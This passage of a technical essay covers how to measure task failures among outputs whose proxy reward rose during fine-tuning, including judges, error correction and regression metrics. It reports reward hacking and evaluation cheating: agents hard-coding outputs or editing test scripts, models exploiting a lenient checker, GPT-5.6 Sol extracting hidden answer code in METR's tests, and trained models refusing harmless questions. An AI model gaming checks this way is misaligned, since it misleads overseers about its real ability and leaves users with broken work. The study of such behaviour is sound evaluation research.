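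The constant does not affect training either. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) includes a proof that $r$ and $r'$ have the same optimal policy under a KL penalty. In the formula used earlier for the three-output example, adding $c(x)$ multiplies every answer's weight by the same factor, which cancels when the weights are rescaled. Selecting on raw scores would therefore sort prompts partly by a quantity that the preference data did not determine and that had no effect on training.

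For example, suppose that on prompt A the baseline's answer scores 7.0 and the tuned model's 6.5, and on prompt B they score −1.0 and 2.0. A rule that keeps every tuned answer that scores above 5 selects A, where the reward fell, and drops B, where it rose by 3.

In practice the constants evidently carry some information about which prompts have good answers. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski pooled answers to many prompts and kept the 30 per cent with the highest scores. When they first subtracted each prompt's reference mean from the scores, the selected answers had lower helpfulness ratings for all six of their main reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. Someone filtering training data should probably keep this information, but it makes failures among gains harder to measure. Raw scores favour prompts on which answers tend to be good anyway, so a low failure rate among high scorers might only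 mean that their prompts were easy.

The arbitrary constant comes from comparing answers only within a prompt. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory does not require this. Comparing answers to different prompts as well would tie the constants together. Outcome reward models, described in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), learn from answers individually labeled correct or incorrect, so their scores are estimated probabilities with no free constant. (Training on pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer to the same prompt brings the constant back.) Unit tests and rubrics also have a fixed scale. The difference from the baseline is still the right condition for all of these, because the baseline may already have had the same high score.

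### Thresholds and the size of the gain

With a threshold of zero, only the sign of the difference matters. A strictly increasing rescaling $f$ of the proxy does not change that sign, because $r_1>r_0$ exactly when $f(r_1)>f(r_0)$. Laboratories that report the same reward on a 0-to-1, 0-to-100 or logarithmic scale would therefore select the same pairs.

Only a threshold of zero is sure to select the same pairs when rewards are converted to another scale that preserves their order. Suppose the reward rises from 1 to 2 in one pair and from 8 to 10 in another. The second pair has the larger gain on the original scale (2 against 1), but the first has the larger gain on a natural-log scale (0.69 against 0.22). A threshold of 1.5 on the original scale keeps only the second pair. No log threshold can do the same, because any that keeps the second pair also keeps the first. If baseline rewards are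 averaged, changing the scale can alter the selection even with a threshold of zero, because the average of the logs is not generally the log of the average.

For Bradley–Terry rewards, a non-linear rescaling can also make the gain depend on the prompt's constant again, as *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) explains. If the baseline scores 0 and the tuned model 1, passing each score through $\sigma$ gives a gain of 0.23. If both scores are 4 higher, the gain is only 0.01. The paper avoids this by subtracting a reference answer's reward before the transformation. For the paired metric, the baseline answer can serve as the reference.

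On the original Bradley–Terry scale, the difference in reward between two answers gives the predicted probability that people would prefer one to the other. If the tuned answer scores 0.1 higher, people are predicted to prefer it 52.5 per cent of the time, and if it scores 1.1 higher, 75 per cent of the time. An evaluator who wants to leave out trivial gains could therefore choose the threshold as a preference probability, as long as nobody has rescaled the rewards since the reward model was trained.

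It is better still to show what happens at every threshold. Sort the gains by size, divide them into groups with equal numbers of at-risk answers, and plot the failure rate and the at-risk loss rate in each group. The invented example from the previous section had 420 at-risk answers among its gains, of which the tuned model lost 100. Here are two ways those losses could be distributed:

| Size of gain | Answers at risk | Lost, rising pattern | Lost, flat pattern |
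|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest third | 140 | 10 (7%) | 33 (24%) |
| Middle third | 140 | 30 (21%) | 34 (24%) |
| Largest third | 140 | 60 (43%) | 33 (24%) |

In the rising pattern, the answers whose proxy scores rose most are the most likely to have gone wrong. This would be expected if the model had found something the proxy overvalues, and further optimisation would be risky. In the flat pattern, the size of the gain is unrelated to whether the answer broke, which suggests forgetting, chance or errors that the proxy makes equally often everywhere. A falling pattern would be good news, since the largest gains would be the most trustworthy. The choice of threshold can also matter. In the table, counting only the largest third of gains raises the at-risk loss rate from 24 to 43 per cent in the rising pattern and leaves it unchanged in the flat one.

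*IR³* (2026), a paper on reconstructing a model's reward function from its behaviour, gives a reason to examine the highest-scoring answers separately. It measures how far two rewards agree on their top 10 per cent of answers, on the grounds that hacking occurs there and overall correlations can miss disagreements in that range.

A plot against reward gain can rise even when the proxy is not at fault. Large gains are possible only where the baseline scored poorly, so they may be concentrated on hard prompts, and some will be large only because the baseline's sample was unusually bad. The concentration on hard prompts affects the at-risk loss rate less than the failure rate. Plotting separate curves for low and high baseline rewards would help further.

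### Pass/fail proxies and ceilings

A pass/fail proxy can rise only from 0 to 1, so every threshold from 0 up to but not including 1 selects the same pairs, the newly credited ones. All gains are the same size, so there is nothing to plot.

The proportion of unit tests passed can be a different proxy from the training reward. In Wang and colleagues' coding environments, a program ordinarily earned a reward of 1 for passing all its tests and 0 otherwise, so going from six tests passed in ten to eight would not have raised the reward. Sampling several answers to each prompt and comparing the share that pass all their tests gives a graded measure without changing the reward function.

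The more serious problem is that answers already at full reward cannot gain more. As Wahi notes, an exploit can be present from the beginning, and in that case the metric never counts it.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* reports an experiment in which a ceiling on the reward would hide most of the losses. Before reinforcement learning, the verifier accepted 69.5 per cent of the model's answers, and 30.5 per cent of all answers were correct. Afterwards, it accepted 99.4 per cent, and only 2.2 per cent of all answers were correct. The published totals also imply that the verifier accepted almost every correct answer at the start, so the reward for those answers could not rise. Comparing paired answers from before and after training would therefore give a loss rate among gains of about zero, even though training cut the share of correct answers by more than nine-tenths.

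The failure rate among gains would be a better measure here. At least 29.9 per cent of answers must have been newly accepted and at most 2.2 per cent could be correct, so the rate would be 93 per cent or higher. But it would still leave out the 39 per cent of answers that were wrong and already had full reward before reinforcement learning began.

Counting failures among all passing answers, as Khalifa and colleagues do, would include prompts where the baseline answer already passed, but it would also mix old failures with new ones. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, for instance, 87 of 300 randomly chosen patches that passed the tests during reinforcement learning were false positives, 97 were correct and 116 remained undetermined. These counts are useful for judging the tests, but they are not evidence that training caused the false positives. With any bounded proxy,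 an evaluator should report how many baseline answers were already at the maximum and give the tuned model's failure rate on those prompts separately.

Ceilings also affect graded rewards. On a scale from 0 to 1, an answer with a baseline reward of 0.9 can rise by at most 0.1, so it can never meet a threshold that requires an increase of 0.2. With a moving baseline, successful training brings more answers to the maximum over time, so each window has fewer possible gains than the last.

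### Rewards with several components

Many rewards are sums, and a sum can rise because of a part that matters little. On a harmless prompt, the main term in Yao and colleagues' outcome-only reward is 1.5 for an answer and −1.5 for a refusal. The reward also subtracts 0.01 for each word and 0.3 for heavy repetition, and adds 0.1 if the response is longer than five words. If the baseline refuses a harmless question in 20 words and the tuned model refuses it in 12, the reward rises by 0.08. With a threshold of zero, this counts as a gain, and if the judge objects to the refusal, their metric counts it as a newly rewarded failure, even though the baseline also refused.

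The opposite error, excluding real failures, is worse. When the tuned model refuses a harmless question that the baseline answered, the reward falls by 3 points before the smaller terms are counted. The length penalty could make up for that only if the baseline's answer were about 300 words longer than the refusal. Yao and colleagues limited responses in training to 256 tokens, so within that limit no such switch could raise the reward. With this reward, their condition therefore excludes new refusals of clearly harmless prompts, although new refusals of harmless questions are one of the main failures they were looking for. The model presumably learns to refuse because refusing raises the reward on risky prompts, and then refuses harmless ones too. A high failure rate among outputs whose reward rose must therefore come from something else in this setting, such as shorter versions of old refusals.

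The condition should still use the total, because that is what training raised, but it helps to record which component accounts for each rise. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026), on image generation, hypothesizes that components which predict human preferences poorly are the easiest to exploit. Splitting the failure rate by component would test this directly.

When individual rubric criteria are counted, a new credit need not mean a higher reward. Suppose a rubric has three criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2. An answer that first meets the criteria worth 5 and 3, and later those worth 5 and 2, has gained one credit, but its reward has fallen from 0.8 to 0.7. Mahmoud and colleagues include such credits in their rate, which is reasonable for finding the verifier's mistakes, but their condition is therefore not the same as a proxy gain.

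### The KL penalty

Training usually maximises the proxy reward minus a KL penalty, so an evaluator has to decide which of the two quantities must rise. If the baseline is also the reference model, its own penalty is zero, and including the penalty turns the condition for a gain into

$$r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_0)>\tau+\lambda\log\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}.$$

Each pair effectively gets its own threshold, which is higher for answers that the reference model was unlikely to give. Yao and colleagues trained with a penalty weight of 0.04. At that weight, a 100-token answer whose log-probability has risen by an average of 0.25 per token loses 1 point, the same amount their length term deducts for 100 extra words. Their metric omits this penalty and compares scores from the reward function alone.

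Leaving the penalty out is the better default. The penalty contains no information about whether an answer did the task, and including it would remove many of the unusual answers on which the proxy is most likely to be wrong. It would also make runs with different penalty weights hard to compare. The version with the penalty is useful for checking whether the objective as a whole favoured the failures. If the failures disappear from the gains once the penalty is included, the penalty at least counted against them.

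Not every term that involves the reference model is a penalty, though. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) introduces CALIF, a method that calibrates its reward against a reference model. With the KL weight set to zero, CALIF still needs the reference model to compute the reward, and training still improved the model's compliance with instructions while largely preserving response quality. A simple rule is to set the penalty weight to zero and compare the remaining reward.

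## Deciding what counts as a task failure

After selecting the proxy gains, an evaluator needs a judge to assess both answers in each pair. Every kind of judge makes mistakes, but the mistakes that damage this metric most are the ones the proxy also makes. The gains include bad answers that the proxy overrates, and if the judge overrates them too, they are not counted as failures.

In the extreme case, the judge passes any answer whose proxy reward reaches a fixed threshold. If the baseline answer in a gain passes, the tuned answer also passes because its reward is higher. The loss rate is therefore zero for any model, however bad its answers are.

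### Answer keys and hidden tests

Grading against an answer key takes little effort, is repeatable, and isn't affected by tone or length, so it is a good check on a reward model. It misses every fault outside the final answer, such as made-up steps in the working. It also can't serve as a check if training used the same key.

Answer keys also contain errors. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) had experts examine 300 solutions to hard science problems. About 3 per cent of the problems had a wrong reference answer or could not be solved as stated. A wrong key raises the failure rate but rarely creates a false loss, because the baseline would first have to match the wrong answer.

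Researchers usually judge programs with tests that the model never sees. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026), in *EvilGenie*, gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems, with most of the tests in a file the agents could read and edit. They hid 30 per cent of each problem's tests, up to ten. On the 145 problems with a clear specification, six of Claude Code's programs passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Human review showed that one had the expected outputs written into it, three used heuristics that do not solve the problem in general, and two were honest attempts.

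Gabor and colleagues count the two honest attempts as false alarms because they were looking for cheating. All six verdicts are right for counting task failures, since none of the programs fully solved its problem. But the hidden tests missed three other heuristic programs, which passed every test. Reward hacking also occurred without a task failure, when a Gemini agent edited the test script but submitted a correct program.

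The three heuristic programs passed because the problem's tests covered the possible inputs poorly. Hidden tests drawn at random from the same suite have the same gaps as the visible ones, so if the visible tests supplied the training reward, it is safer to have someone else write the hidden ones.

On the other nine problems, the tests contradicted the specification or accepted only one of several valid outputs. Codex hard-coded answers on four of those nine, compared with one of the 145 clear problems. An evaluator should remove such problems before comparing models, because a correct program can fail them while one with copied outputs passes.

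### People and model judges

People can notice failures that nobody anticipated. In one solution that Ren and colleagues collected, the model claimed to have checked exhaustively that a number was prime. A model judge accepted the claim, but an expert did the arithmetic and found that the number was $23^2\times1867$.

A rater in a hurry would probably also accept a failed output that the proxy rewarded. This matters most when the proxy is a reward model, because raters like those who trained it would share its bias toward confident or lengthy answers. Experts with enough time and a reference answer are a better check.

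Model judges are cheap enough to run on every answer, but their accuracy depends on how much work it takes to reach a verdict. Gabor and colleagues tested seven models as judges of programs from Codex and Claude Code. On the clear problems, human reviewers found no errors by two of the judges. But there were just 12 real cases, and the reviewers only spot-checked the programs that no method had flagged, so they could have missed a case among them.

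A judge can see hard-coded outputs in a program's text, but may have to redo a scientific derivation to assess it. Ren and colleagues had much worse results with derivations. Their panel of three strong models missed 39 per cent of the solutions that experts had labeled as shortcuts and wrongly flagged 17 per cent of the others.

A list of known faults makes the judge's work easier. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, gave GPT-4 descriptions of common hacking behaviours, such as redundancy and excessive caution, and asked whether each response showed them. They report over 95 per cent agreement with people. But a judge with a list may overlook exploits that aren't on it, and training against a proxy tends to produce new ones.

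Models may also judge their own work more leniently. GPT-5.2 flagged 35.3 per cent of its own solutions and 41.9 per cent of other models' solutions, although the two sets of solutions may have differed. Ren and colleagues barred models from judging themselves. For the same reason, the judge should not be the model that supplied the training reward, or one closely related to it.

### Removing the loophole

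If the evaluator knows the flaw in the proxy, a counterfactual test can show whether an answer depended on it. Wang and colleagues, who planted loopholes in maths and coding environments, call a response a hacking sample if it earns the proxy reward only while the loophole exists. Their test depends on where the loophole is:

- If the checker is at fault, they score the same response again with a sound one. In the environment that accepted any negative number, a response of −22 to a problem with the answer 48 now fails.
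- If the prompt gives away the answer, they put a wrong answer in its place and run the model again. They describe this as stricter than deleting the hint. A model that solves the problem should ignore the wrong number, and one that copies will copy it.

Rescoring evaluates the original response, while rerunning produces a new one and so shows whether the model relies on the hint. An answer copied from a correct hint is correct, so an answer key would pass it. A model that could have solved the problem but trusts the hint also fails the rerun. A single rerun can fail by chance, so it makes sense to sample several. The baseline also needs several samples before the result can be called a loss.

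Wang and colleagues compared these labels with the verdicts of a second model that checked the reasoning for signs of cheating. Some of the trained models wrote a plausible derivation and then added a minus sign at the end, so their reasoning contained little evidence of cheating. In one experiment, the second model's F1 score, which combines the share of real cases it found with the share of its flags that were correct, levelled off near 0.7 for maths and stayed below 0.1 for code.

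The TRACE detector works without prior knowledge of the loophole. It cuts the model's reasoning off at several points, forces an answer at each, and measures how early the model can earn the reward. In the same experiment, it scored close to 1.0 for maths and 0.6 for code. But because it measures how little reasoning the reward required, a model that writes long explanations of easy problems can also get a high TRACE score.

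Counterfactual tests work best as a supplement to another judge, because they find only failures that depend on the loophole under test. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that the loopholes in these experiments were artificial and simple. Real loopholes may be harder to remove cleanly.

### Missing and unreadable answers

Some outputs cannot be judged because the model refused, ran out of space or wrote an answer that the grading program cannot read. Dropping these cases can make a decline look like an improvement. Ren and colleagues tried a prompt that told models to plan their derivation, mark guessed steps and say so if they could not solve a problem rigorously. The share of problems answered correctly fell from 41.5 to 33.3 per cent, and the models declined to answer 22.5 per cent. They were right on 43.0 per cent of the problems they answered, so an evaluator who dropped the rest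 would report a slight gain. Fine-tuning can have the same effect. A later section describes a fine-tuned legal model that stopped answering.

The safest default is to count a missing answer as a failure, since the user received nothing useful. A refusal is a success if the model was supposed to refuse. An answer that can't be parsed because its format is wrong is a failure if another program has to process it. If a person will read it instead, someone should check whether the content is right.

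Formatting can also distort the baseline's results. A baseline that has not yet learned the required format may give many correct answers that the parser marks wrong. Those prompts are excluded from the at-risk group, so if the tuned model answers them incorrectly in the right format, the regression isn't counted.

The earlier worked example had 420 at-risk answers among the gains, of which the tuned model lost 100. Suppose 40 of those 100 were unreadable. The at-risk loss rate is 23.8 per cent (100/420) if the unreadable answers count as failures, 15.8 per cent (60/380) if they are excluded, and 14.3 per cent (60/420) if they count as successes. When the range is this wide, the report should give all three figures.

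### Right answers reached by a shortcut

Ren and colleagues collected 3,528 solutions from eleven models to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They looked for correct answers in which guessing, search or recall had replaced the step the problem was meant to test. For example, one model had to derive the shape of a hanging elastic rope. It got stuck, recalled that the answer was a parabola, and added two lines of justification.

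Ren and colleagues' panel flagged as shortcuts between 8.2 per cent (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) and 44.1 per cent (GPT-4.1) of the answers that an answer key would mark correct. Giving no credit for flagged answers lowered GPT-5.5's score from 48.1 to 38.0 per cent. Ren and colleagues call the flag rates lower bounds because missed shortcuts outnumbered wrong flags in a sample where experts labeled 35 per cent of solutions as shortcuts. At the same error rates, wrong flags would outnumber missed shortcuts if fewer than about 30 per cent of solutions were shortcuts, so the claim is doubtful for models with low flag rates.

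The "shortcut" label is also open to dispute. In Ren and colleagues' main mathematical example, a model had to find six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. It estimated their size, searched nearby and found six that matched. The matching product proves the answer correct, since a number has only one factorisation into primes, but Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because it bypassed the intended number theory.

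Whether a shortcut is a task failure depends on what the task is for. A correct guess is enough for someone who only needs the six primes, but it is poor evidence if the score is meant to measure whether a model can derive results. The paired metric can use either definition, as long as the judge applies the same one to both answers. If both models guessed correctly, the pair counts as two successes or two failures, depending on the definition, and neither outcome is a loss.

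### Cheating during the evaluation

The same choice arises when a model breaks the rules of a test. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, encountered an extreme case in June 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

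METR considers a model to be cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task disallows. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
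|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure underestimates a model that could have done the task without cheating, while counting it as success credits the model with work it may be unable to do. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

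METR's usual rule is also the best default for measuring failures among outputs whose proxy score rose. The metric should count cases where cheating raised the proxy score but the work is not done. The result then describes what the model did, so a high failure rate does not show that the model was incapable of the task.

### Losses of quality

Many tasks have no right answer, only better and worse ones. A pass mark converts a graded score into a pass or fail, but it misses large declines that don't cross the mark and exaggerates tiny ones that do. With a pass mark of 5 out of 10, a fall from 5.1 to 4.9 counts as a failure, but a fall from 9 to 6 does not.

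Comparing the two answers directly avoids this. Miao and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge which of two responses was better or whether they tied. They ran every comparison twice with the order reversed, because model judges can favour a response because of its position. On one set of prompts, responses from a model trained with their method won 72 per cent of comparisons with the model before reinforcement learning, tied 19 per cent and lost 9 per cent. The usual summary is a win rate that counts ties as half a win, which is 81.5 per cent here. The loss rate among gains instead uses the share of losses, counting only pairs in which the proxy rose.

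A strict version of pairwise comparison counts a loss only if the judge rates the tuned answer worse in both presentation orders. Pairwise comparison carries the greatest risk of blind spots shared with the reward model, because a judge asked which answer is better is doing the same task as a preference-trained reward model. It may have the same bias toward length and polish. Asking the judge about a specific fault, such as whether the answer contains a false statement, makes its task less similar to the reward model's.

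### Correcting for the judge's errors

If the judge's error rates are known, an evaluator can correct the failure rate for them. Let the sensitivity $s$ be the share of real failures that the judge flags, and the specificity $t$ the share of real successes that it passes. If the true failure rate is $p$, the judge flags

$$o=s\,p+(1-t)(1-p)$$

of the answers. The first term is the failures it catches and the second is the successes it wrongly flags. Solving for $p$ gives

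$$p=\frac{o+t-1}{s+t-1}.$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives this for model judges and credits it to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

With $s=0.90$ and $t=0.95$, an observed rate of 10 per cent means a true rate of $0.05/0.85$, or about 5.9 per cent. Out of 1,000 answers, 59 are failures, and the judge catches 53 of them. It also flags 47 of the 941 successes, so nearly half of the apparent failures are the judge's mistakes, even though its error rates look low.

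To estimate $s$ and $t$, people label a calibration sample that the judge also scores. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* how uncertainty in those estimates carries over to the result. In their example, a judge recognises 90 per cent of correct answers and 70 per cent of incorrect ones, and marks 30 per cent of a test set correct. Even with unlimited test data, it takes about 200 labels to get a 95 per cent interval narrower than 10 points. Sometimes it is better to skip the judge. On a benchmark of human preferences, none of the seven models they tried was accurate enough to give a corrected estimate with less variance than an estimate from the human labels alone.

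Loss rates need more care because they combine two verdicts. Suppose tuning has changed nothing, and that of 1,000 pairs, both answers are right in 600 and both are wrong in 400. If the judge above makes independent errors on the two answers, it will still report about 65 losses. In 29 of them it wrongly failed a right tuned answer, and in 36 it wrongly passed a wrong baseline answer and correctly failed the tuned one. The observed at-risk loss rate is 10.6 per cent, although the true rate is zero.

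The correction also works answer by answer. Let $f=1$ if the judge flags an answer and 0 otherwise, and replace it with

$$\hat f=\frac{f+t-1}{s+t-1},$$

which equals the true failure indicator on average. The mean of $(1-\hat f_0)\,\hat f_1$ over all gains, with subscripts 0 and 1 for the baseline and tuned answers, then estimates the loss rate, and dividing it by the mean of $1-\hat f_0$ gives the at-risk rate. In this example both come to zero, as they should. If the judge tends to make the same mistake on both answers to a prompt, there will be fewer false losses and this version will correct too much.

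### When the correction breaks

The formula is unreliable when the judge is barely better than chance, because $s+t$ is then close to 1, the denominator is close to zero, and small errors in the estimates change the result greatly. The result can also fall below 0 or above 100 per cent. With $t=0.95$, an observed rate of 3 per cent gives a true rate of −2.4 per cent, which means that either the observed rate was low by chance or the judge's specificity is higher than the calibration estimate.

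A less obvious problem arises when the judge's error rates are measured on answers unlike the ones being scored. Lee and colleagues assume that the judge's mistakes depend only on whether an answer is actually correct. Under that assumption, their correction for those mistakes still works when one model fails more often than another. Tuning against a proxy is likely to violate the assumption, because it changes the kinds of failures as well as how many there are.

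Suppose a judge catches 95 per cent of ordinary failures but only 45 per cent of those written in the confident style that the proxy rewards. If 10 per cent of the baseline's failures are in that style, the judge catches 90 per cent of its failures overall, so $s=0.90$. If 60 per cent of the tuned model's failures are in that style, $s=0.65$. Let $t$ be 0.95 for both models.

| | Baseline | Tuned model |
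|---|---|---|
| True failure rate | 20% | 25% |
| Rate the judge reports | 22% | 20% |
| Corrected with the baseline's $s$ and $t$ | 20% | 17.6% |

The tuned model is worse, but the corrected figures show it as better.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found a similar reversal in real data. It compared two models on biology questions, one of which was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate. The judge was much worse at grading that model's answers, with $s+t-1$ at 0.09 compared with 0.38 for the other model. Uncorrected verdicts put the better model 12.7 points behind. Correction with shared error rates put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. A method that used separate labels for each model got the direction right but overstated the lead, at about 15 points.

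Fiedler recommends reporting $s$, $t$ and $s+t-1$ for each model, with confidence intervals, and weakening the claim if they are low or differ between models. These figures can be badly wrong for a different set of problems. Ren and colleagues measured a 17 per cent rate of wrong flags for their panel on hard problems. On easy problems the panel flagged only 2.2 per cent of all solutions, so applying the correction there with the same error rates would give an impossible shortcut rate of about −33 per cent.

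The best remedy is to label answers from the group under study, the tuned model's own proxy gains. Experts can check a random sample of the flagged answers and another of the unflagged ones. If they find failures in a share $a$ of the flagged and $b$ of the unflagged, the failure rate is

$$p=a\,o+b\,(1-o).$$

When Ren and colleagues used this form with an earlier, single-model judge, their estimate for mathematics rose from 31 to about 37 per cent. Lee and colleagues point out that the shares change with the failure rate even if the judge stays the same, so the shares need measuring again for every model.

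### Panels of three

When several judges vote, the voting rule determines which errors remain. Suppose each of three judges wrongly rejects 10 per cent of successful answers and correctly rejects 90 per cent of failures. If their errors are independent, all three reject a successful answer with probability $0.1^3$, and at least two do with probability $3(0.1^2)(0.9)+0.1^3$. The last two columns of the table show the results when all three err together on 5 per cent of answers and independently on the rest, with each judge's overall error rate still 10 per cent.

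| Votes needed to call a failure | Successes wrongly rejected | Failures caught | Wrongly rejected, shared errors | Caught, shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge alone | 10% | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Any one of three | 27.1% | 99.9% | 19.2% | 95.0% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 97.2% | 5.8% | 94.2% |
| All three | 0.1% | 72.9% | 5.0% | 80.8% |

If the judges' errors are independent, requiring a unanimous vote almost never flags a good answer but misses more than a quarter of the failures. Mahmoud and colleagues use this rule for their panel. It works well for showing that failures exist, because nearly every flagged answer is a real failure. A majority vote is better for finding most of the failures. If 100 of 1,000 answers are failures, a unanimous vote flags 74 answers and a majority vote flags 122. The correction above still applies to either count, using the panel's own $s$ and $t$.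 Requiring only one vote is useful for choosing which answers a person should check, as Gabor and colleagues did with five model judges.

Shared errors remove much of the benefit of using three judges. Requiring a unanimous vote now marks 5 per cent of good answers as failures, fifty times as many as before, because the judges tend to make the same mistakes. It also catches more real failures, since the judges agree more often, but it loses most of its advantage in avoiding false accusations. Under a majority vote, false accusations and missed failures both roughly double. If the judges' errors coincided completely, three judges would be no better than one.

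Real panels appear to be much closer to the second case. On Ren and colleagues' development examples, the best single judge agreed with the experts at a Cohen's kappa of 0.529 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), and the panel of three reached only 0.547. Replacing one of the three with a weaker model lowered the panel's kappa to 0.464 or less. Many of the remaining errors came from solutions that the judges could not check without redoing difficult scientific work, and voting does not help when none of the models can do that work. Adding a judge that works differently, for example by running the calculation, should help more than adding another model that only reads the answer.

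## How the rate differs from average accuracy and other summary measures

Developers usually compare two versions of a model by average accuracy, the share of prompts that each version gets right. Write $a_0$ and $a_1$ for the accuracy of the baseline and the tuned model. Prompts that both models get right add the same amount to each average and cancel, which leaves only the answers that changed:

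$$a_1-a_0=P(c_0=0,\;c_1=1)-P(c_0=1,\;c_1=0).$$

In the invented example with 1,000 prompts, tuning changed 125 answers from wrong to right and 105 from right to wrong, so accuracy rose from 60 to 62 per cent. Of the 105 answers that became wrong, 100 were on prompts where the proxy rose. Accuracy would have risen by the same 2 points if tuning had fixed 20 answers and broken none, or fixed 400 and broken 380.

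The same identity applies within each group of prompts. On the 700 prompts where the proxy rose, the model fixed 110 answers and broke 100, so accuracy rose by 1.4 points. On the other 300, it fixed 15 and broke 5, so accuracy rose by 3.3 points. Accuracy therefore improved more where the proxy did not rise, which is a bad sign for the proxy, and the overall change in accuracy does not show it.

### When accuracy is enough

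The two accuracies do put limits on the losses:

$$\max(0,\;a_0-a_1)\;\le\;P(c_0=1,\;c_1=0)\;\le\;\min(a_0,\;1-a_1).$$

The lower limit holds because accuracy cannot fall by more than the share of answers lost. The upper limit holds because every lost answer is one that the baseline got right and the tuned model got wrong.

If accuracy rises from 60 to 62 per cent, the share of prompts whose answers went from right to wrong could be anywhere from 0 to 38 per cent, a range so wide that it gives almost no information. If accuracy falls from 60 to 20 per cent, that share must be between 40 and 60 per cent, so the model lost at least two-thirds of the baseline's correct answers. When losses are this large and few newly correct answers offset them, comparing accuracy before and after training is enough to establish that the model got worse. For example, the accuracy of the legal model that stopped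 answering fell from 50.0 to 7.2 per cent, so it lost at least 86 per cent of the answers it had been getting right. Pairing its answers could still show which ones the reward had favoured.

Accuracy is also the right measure for someone who is choosing between two models and has used neither. Losses matter more to people who already rely on the old model for particular tasks, and to a developer who wants to know how the training reward is affecting the model.

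### Different denominators for the same losses

Software updates led researchers to begin counting losses. In the software industry, a *regression* is something that worked before an update and fails after it. *Positive-Congruent Training* gives the example of a photo collection in which a better classifier mislabels pictures that the old one labeled correctly.

Some of its results show that accuracy is a poor guide to how many images a new model gets wrong that the old one got right. Two image classifiers with the same architecture and training data, but different random starting weights, were both 78.3 per cent accurate and differed on 10.4 per cent of the test images. Since their accuracy was equal, replacing either one with the other would introduce errors on about 5.2 per cent of the images and correct errors on as many. In another experiment, two new classifiers had nearly the same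 error rate, 30.3 and 30.5 per cent, but the first introduced errors on 6.4 per cent of images and the second on 2.4 per cent. The difference was that the second had an extra training term that kept its outputs close to the old model's, with more weight on images the old model had classified correctly.

One of the two versions of the negative flip rate introduced earlier divides the losses by all items, and the other, Sheng and Lu's, divides them by the items that the old model got right. Backward trust compatibility, a measure from 2020, is one minus Sheng and Lu's rate. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (Cai, Mansimov and colleagues, 2022) divides the losses by the new model's errors. The result, called the *negative flip impact*, is the share of the new model's errors that the old model did not make.

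*Positive-Congruent Training* also has a relative rate, which allows for the fact that a less accurate model has more chances to break things. It divides the losses by the number expected if the two models' errors were unrelated. For the 105 losses in the worked example, the four versions are:

| Divide the losses by | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 105/1,000 | 10.5% |
| Prompts the baseline got right | 105/600 | 17.5% |
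| Prompts the tuned model gets wrong | 105/380 | 27.6% |
| Losses expected from unrelated errors | 10.5%/(60% × 38%) | 46% |

A relative rate of 100 per cent would mean that the tuned model was as likely to fail a prompt the baseline had solved as any other prompt. At 46 per cent, the tuned model was still less likely to fail a prompt the baseline had solved, but only by about half.

The negative flip impact has the least stable denominator, because it depends on how many prompts neither model can solve. Adding 620 impossible prompts to the test set would raise the tuned model's errors from 380 to 1,000 and lower the impact from 27.6 to 10.5 per cent without adding any negative flips.

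The result also depends on whether one counts sentences or words. Cai and colleagues studied parsers, programs that work out the grammatical structure of a sentence as a tree. They trained the same parser twice with different random seeds. Of whole sentences, 3.7 per cent went from right to wrong, and these made up 10 per cent of the second parser's errors. Of single words, only 1.6 per cent went from right to wrong, but these made up 19 per cent of its errors. When they replaced the language model at the base of another parser with a larger one, accuracy rose by 1.3 points, but a quarter of the new parser's errors were on sentences the old one had parsed correctly.

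### Losses when answers have scores

For tasks with graded answers, such as summarisation, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, take the difference between the new and old scores on each item. They report the share of items whose score rose, the share whose score fell, and the average size of each kind of change. These four numbers give a version of the accuracy identity for scores:

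$$\text{average change}=(\text{share up})\times(\text{average rise})-(\text{share down})\times(\text{average fall}).$$

Suppose 60 per cent of summaries improve by 0.5 points, 30 per cent get worse by 0.8, and the rest stay the same. The average rises by $0.30-0.24=0.06$ points, even though nearly a third of the summaries get worse and the average fall is larger than the average rise. The paired metric can likewise include the share of outputs that got worse and their average fall, counting only outputs whose training reward rose.

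Echterhoff and colleagues would also count a multiple-choice item on which both models are wrong but choose different answers. They argue that users learn to work around a model's familiar mistakes, so a new mistake causes them trouble. That is a reason to care about consistency, but the pair of answers is not a loss in the sense used here, because neither model did the task.

### A study of language-model updates

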